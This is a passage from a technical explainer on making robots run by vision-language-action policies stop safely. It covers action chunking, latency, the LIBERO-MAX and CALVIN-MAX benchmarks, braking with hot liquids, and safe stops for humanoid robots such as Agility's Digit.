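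The hand that replaces the box may not trigger an alarm, because a robot that clears tables has seen thousands of hands near plates and its stored scenes will contain plenty of them. If its builder removes every scene with a hand, each reach becomes an anomaly. At 180 reaches an hour and 3 s per review, the robot would spend 9 minutes of every hour under review for hands alone.

One remedy is to review the scene at regular intervals as well as after alarms, much as Sentinel does. This can catch lasting hazards, such as a pan left on a hot stove. If each review takes 3 s and the next begins immediately, the reaction time is between 3 and 6 s, which is far too long for a hand beside the gripper. If half of the hazards that the detector misses last long enough, and the reviewer recognizes 90% of those, the cascade's total rises from 85.5% to about 87.8%. The gain could be smaller, since hazards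 that look ordinary to the detector may also be hard for the reviewer to recognize.

Regular reviews also remove part of the reason for having a cascade, because if they run back to back, the slow model is always busy and the detector saves no computing time. An alarm that arrives during a review must interrupt it or wait. If it waits, AESOP's K has to cover two reviews instead of one, so every fallback must stay within reach for 6 s of flight.

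More frequent reviews give the reviewer more chances to stop the robot by mistake. In the aircraft scenarios, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 10% of harmless anomalies. Ordinary scenes should be easier, but even a 1% error rate would cause a needless stop every 5 minutes if reviews ran back to back. One review a minute would reduce that to a stop every 100 minutes, but the robot could then take up to 63 s to respond to a hazard that the detector missed.

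## Interrupting a sequence of actions already committed

When a robot run by a VLA policy is ordered to stop, it usually still has actions in its queue. The policy chose them from an image taken before the hazard appeared, and the motors carry them out in order unless another program intervenes.

### Why policies plan in chunks

A policy that chose one action at a time would need a new computation for every command, with only 20 ms for each at 50 commands per second. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, note that π0 takes 46 ms on an RTX 4090 to process its inputs, before it begins to compute any motion. Computing a chunk of actions together spreads this work over many commands.

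Chunks also make the motion more consistent. If an arm could pass either over or under an obstacle, a policy that chooses again at every step may alternate between the two routes. Executing more of each chunk prevents this but delays the response to anything new. As a compromise, many policies execute about half of each chunk and discard the rest.

Suppose a policy produces 50 actions at a time for an arm that executes 50 per second. The camera takes a new image after every 25 actions, and the policy computes the next chunk in 100 ms while the arm keeps moving:

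- 0 ms: the camera captures image A, with nobody near the arm. A hand arrives just afterwards.
- 100 ms: the chunk from image A is ready, and the arm starts to follow it.
- 500 ms: the camera captures image B, with the hand in view.
- 600 ms: the chunk from image B is ready.

The robot does not respond to the hand for almost 0.6 s, which is half a second of motion from the old chunk plus the latency. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s covers nearly 30 cm in that time.

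### Computing the next chunk during motion

Two successive chunks may not fit together. If the old one takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it under, the arm jerks when it switches at 600 ms. Averaging the two could send the arm straight into the obstacle. Real-time chunking (RTC), which Black and colleagues developed at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, makes each new chunk continue the previous one.

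In the example, the arm executes five more old actions while the policy computes the next chunk. RTC freezes these five as the start of the new chunk, then generates the remaining actions to fit them, much as photo software fills a gap in a picture to match its surroundings.

The policy generates a chunk by starting from random numbers and correcting them in several steps until they form a plausible motion. At each step, RTC adds a pull toward the old chunk. The pull has a weight of 1 for the frozen actions and 0 for the actions that extend beyond the end of the old chunk. In between, the weight of action i, counting from zero, is

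W_i = c_i (e^(c_i) − 1) / (e − 1), where c_i = (H − s − i) / (H − s − d + 1)

H is the number of actions in a chunk, s the number executed between the starts of two computations, and d the number executed during a computation. With H = 50, s = 25 and d = 5, the first action after the frozen ones has a weight of 0.88. Ten actions later the weight is 0.17, and by the end of the overlap it is almost zero. The new chunk therefore starts close to the old motion and can gradually depart from it.

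With RTC, a real two-armed robot running π0.5 performed the same motion 20% faster than when it paused to compute. It could light a match even with more than 300 ms of latency.

At 50 actions per second, a latency of 300 ms freezes 15 actions, which the policy cannot revise even if its newest image shows a hand. The pull toward the previously planned actions continues beyond the frozen part, so the first free actions may also turn away from the hand less sharply. RTC's smoothness helps with tasks like lighting a match but is a drawback when the robot needs to react abruptly.

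A stop therefore has to act below the policy, in the fast layer, which receives each command just before the motors do. The fast layer can replace the next command within 20 ms, no matter how many actions are queued.

A later method, *FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), tries to compensate for the outdated image by predicting what the camera will see when the next chunk begins. It uses the old image and the actions the arm will execute in the meantime. This works because most of the change in the picture comes from the arm's own movement, but those actions contain no information about a person. Where the moving arm uncovers part of the table, the system can fill in the view from the first image of the episode, so it might predict an empty table where a hand now rests.

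### Releasing the first action early

FASTER, the method that Lu and colleagues used for table tennis, shortens the wait for a new chunk. π0.5 normally refines all the actions in a chunk over ten steps, and the robot receives none of them until the last step is complete. Lu and colleagues found that roughly the first ten actions settle after a few steps, because the current image and the arm's position largely determine them. FASTER therefore finishes the first action in a single step and spends more steps on later ones. The robot receives each action as soon as it is ready and starts moving while the policy refines the rest.

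This cuts the refinement of the first action tenfold, but the policy still has to process the image first, which accounts for the 46 ms in π0's case. Like RTC, FASTER treats the old actions that overlap with the computation as fixed, although a shorter latency means fewer of them. The early action can respond to a hand only if the camera captured it before the computation began.

### Shorter commitments when predictions disagree

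A robot could also vary how much of each chunk it executes. An arm crossing empty space can safely follow a long chunk, while an arm about to grasp something may need a new image after a few actions.

CA³C, the system in Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Commit While Futures Agree*, makes this choice with a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot carries out given actions. The policy proposes several chunks from the same image, and the world model predicts the outcome of each. CA³C then calculates, for each future step k,

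U_k = D_k / M_k

where D_k measures how much the predicted scenes differ from one another and M_k how much they differ from the present scene. If U_k starts to rise faster at some step, the robot executes the chunk only up to that step. If there is no clear bend in the curve, it executes the longest stretch allowed. In either case, it follows the proposal whose predicted outcome is closest to the average.

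Li and colleagues tested CA³C with three policies on 24 simulated tasks in which the robot's starting position or the object layout differed from training.

| Policy | Success with its usual fixed length | Success with CA³C |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 45.8% | 79.0% |
| π0 | 67.9% | 77.7% |
| π0.5 | 88.1% | 93.5% |

With CA³C, π0.5 failed 71.8% less often in the best group of tasks. But much of that gain seems to come from a poor choice of fixed chunk length. π0.5 normally executes five actions per chunk in this benchmark, and raising that to eight brought its success rate to 92.9%. CA³C's remaining advantage is about three episodes out of the 480 run per method. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the gains from CA³C were smaller, at 2.8 to 3.4 percentage points.

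CA³C does not help the robot notice a new hazard sooner, because it decides how many actions to execute before the arm moves. All the proposals start from the same image, so if that image shows no hand, the predictions can agree perfectly on a future without one. The robot then commits to its longest sequence of actions even if a hand is arriving. Proposing several chunks and predicting their outcomes also takes time.

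### What a change in mid-motion does

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well fourteen policies cope when the scene changes during a task. Each policy ran 8,000 simulated cases twice, with identical actions until the gripper came near its target object. At that point, the simulator made a single lasting change in only one of the two runs, such as moving the object or shifting the camera.

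All fourteen policies lost between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points of success. π0.5, one of the best, fell from 79.7% to 65.7%. The loss depended heavily on the kind of change:

| Change | Points lost, lowest to highest of 14 policies |
|---|---|
| Object or its destination moves | 21.2–52.4 |
| Camera shifts or images become noisy | 13.3–49.7 |
| Lighting, textures or clutter change | 1.2–16.2 |
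| Obstacle appears in the arm's path | 1.8–8.3 |

The benchmark scores whether the arm completes the task, so an arm that knocks the obstacle aside and carries on still succeeds. The small loss for obstacles therefore does not show that the arms avoided them.

In six policies with detailed logs, the robot executed an average of 2.0 to 7.5 queued actions between the change and the next camera image. At 20 actions per second, seven actions take 0.35 s. The count ends at the new image, so it excludes the time needed to compute a response.

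Taking images more often did not solve the problem. Four of the policies ran with 2 to 16 actions between images, and at every interval success was at least 11.1 percentage points lower with the change than without it. After a change, X-VLA succeeded in 10.8% of cases with a new image every two actions and 39.2% with one every sixteen. In this test, the policies computed only as many actions at a time as the arm would execute before the next image, so shorter intervals also meant shorter chunks, which tend to make motion inconsistent.

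Outdated actions are only part of the explanation. In a separate test, three policies had 84 cases in which they succeeded if the camera had moved before the task but failed if it moved partway through. In 13 of these, the robot executed no outdated actions after the camera moved.

### Separating the change from its timing

A policy may fail after a change because the change caught it in mid-motion, or because the new scene is simply harder. CALVIN-MAX, a benchmark that builds on LIBERO-MAX, separates these two causes by running each case three times instead of twice. It uses chains of five instructions, such as moving a block and then opening a drawer. Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, calls the three runs Base, Pre and Mid:

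- In Base, nothing changes.
- In Pre, the change is already in place when the affected instruction begins.
- In Mid, the same change arrives while the robot is carrying out that instruction.

All three share the same history up to the start of the instruction. The total loss then splits into two parts:

Mid − Base = (Pre − Base) + (Mid − Pre)

Averaged over ten policies, success was 69.9% in Base, 60.5% in Pre and 63.0% in Mid. The first part, the effect of the changed world, was a drop of about 9.3 points. The second, the effect of timing, was a gain of about 2.4 points when the change came mid-motion.

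Perceptual changes, such as image noise or a shifted camera, affect what the robot sees but not where it has to go. In cases where the change took effect, they did 5.4 points less harm when introduced in mid-motion than from the start (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.4). One would expect more harm in mid-motion, since the robot has already committed to a plan. For physical changes, such as a moved block or a push on the arm, the timing made no detectable difference (−0.6 points, interval −2.2 to 0.9).

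The likely reason is that the robot has already made progress when the change occurs. If the image becomes noisy when the gripper is already above the block, the robot has little left to do from the bad view. To check this, Pakdamansavoji reset the arm and the policy's memory to their state at the start of the instruction but kept the perceptual change. All ten policies then did worse than in Mid, by 3.0 to 20.4 points, partly because the rewound robot had less time left to finish.

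Another test discarded only the queued actions and made the policy replan from the changed view. For X-VLA, which executes 20 actions per chunk, this removed 4.7 points of Mid's 6.2-point advantage over the rewound run. Its queued actions, planned from a clean image, were better than new ones planned from a corrupted image. For three other policies, most of the benefit came from the arm's position and the policy's memory. These differences are only suggestive because they are about as large as those between training runs of the same policy.

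This test covered only perceptual changes, so it does not show what happens when a robot discards its queued actions because an object has moved or a hand has arrived. In runs where a block was moved, the gripper turned toward the new position within a few steps even when the run failed, and it passed through the old position in only 27 of 150 failures. Most of these failures therefore did not happen because the arm was finishing its old plan.

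A revised instruction was the only change that did more harm mid-motion than at the start, and the difference was 9.4 points. This result comes from a small exploratory test, but it matters for safety because some robots can be stopped only by giving the policy a new instruction. It is another reason to send the stop to the fast layer.

CALVIN-MAX, like LIBERO-MAX, measures task success, not injury. None of the changes brings a person into the scene, and a robot that stopped and waited after a change would count as having failed in both.

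### How to stop and restart

Although the queued actions are out of date, they are useful during a stop because they describe the path ahead. An arm that moves at 0.5 m/s and stops in 0.3 s covers 7.5 cm while braking. At 50 actions per second, each action advances it by 1 cm, so the next eight actions contain the whole braking path. The fast layer can slow the arm to a stop along this path. If every joint braked as hard as it could, some would stop before others, and the gripper could swing into space that no safety check had covered. An arm that executes half of each chunk nearly always has eight actions left in the queue. In the earlier example, at least 20 are left when the next chunk takes over.

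The software then has to clear the queue. If it only pauses the queue, the arm resumes its old motion as soon as the stop ends, even if something has since moved into its path. Some software selects each action by clock time. If the clock keeps running during a 0.4 s stop, the software will command the arm to jump 20 cm ahead when it restarts.

A chunk may also arrive after the stop begins. In the example, suppose a hand appears at 520 ms, just after image B, and a distance sensor triggers a stop at 550 ms. At 600 ms, the policy delivers a chunk based on image B, which does not show the hand. If the software accepts this chunk, the arm keeps moving instead of coming to rest. The software should therefore reject every chunk based on an image captured before the arm stopped.

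Once the controller has enough evidence to end the stop, the policy needs a fresh image and the arm's actual position. RTC has to start without an old chunk, or it will pull the new motion toward the one the robot has just abandoned. Policies that use a series of past images, such as the ten frames in one of the CALVIN-MAX policies, also need a fresh series.

X-VLA's result suggests an exception for a brief camera fault, since the old actions may be better than any the policy can plan from a bad image. But a robot with a faulty camera may also fail to detect a hand, so it should finish the old actions only if another sensor is monitoring its path.

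### When standing still is dangerous

A sudden stop can itself cause an injury if the arm is carrying a pan of hot oil. While the arm brakes at a rate a, the surface of the oil tilts by an angle θ given by

tan θ = a/g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². Stopping from 0.5 m/s in 0.3 s means braking at 1.7 m/s². In a pan 28 cm across, the oil then rises 2.4 cm at the front edge, and sloshing can take it higher. Braking at 0.5 m/s² reduces the rise to 0.7 cm, but the arm needs 25 cm to stop instead of 7.5 cm. To stop gently within 7.5 cm, it must carry the pan at no more than 0.27 m/s. A VLM has time to recognize the oil and set this lower speed before the arm lifts the pan.

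The pan is still a hazard after the arm stops. If the stop cuts the power, the gripper may loosen or the arm may sag. Even if the arm holds the pan still, a child can reach up to it. A better fallback is to lower the pan onto a heatproof surface that the VLM has chosen in advance, if the path to it is clear.

A humanoid needs power to stay upright. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company learned this with its warehouse robot, Digit. Agility had added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over if communication with the robot failed, which created a new danger. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down and cuts power only afterwards, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains. Digit's power stays on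 until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

A stop that makes Agility's Digit 5 fall may be worse than no stop. The robot, introduced in September 2026, weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 m tall, according to company figures in 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). If it toppled like a rigid pole, it could hit anyone within about 1.8 m of its feet, and its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. The fall would release more than 1,100 joules, over 2,000 times SARA shield's limit for clamping a hand with a blunt tool.

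Digit 5 has a response designed for this problem. Agility announced that the robot reacts to people by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when somebody comes round a corner. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects (Pearl, 2026, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*). Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of gravity and widens its base, so it is much less likely to topple if it loses power.

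Getting down takes time, however. If it took 2 s, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 m before the robot settled, so the detector that starts the movement has to be much faster than a VLM. Agility detects people using a computer inside the robot, so a lost network connection also cannot disable detection. It intends Digit 5 to share a space with people at a safe distance, without the barriers that surrounded its earlier robots. Agility is also helping to write ISO 25785-1, a planned safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance.
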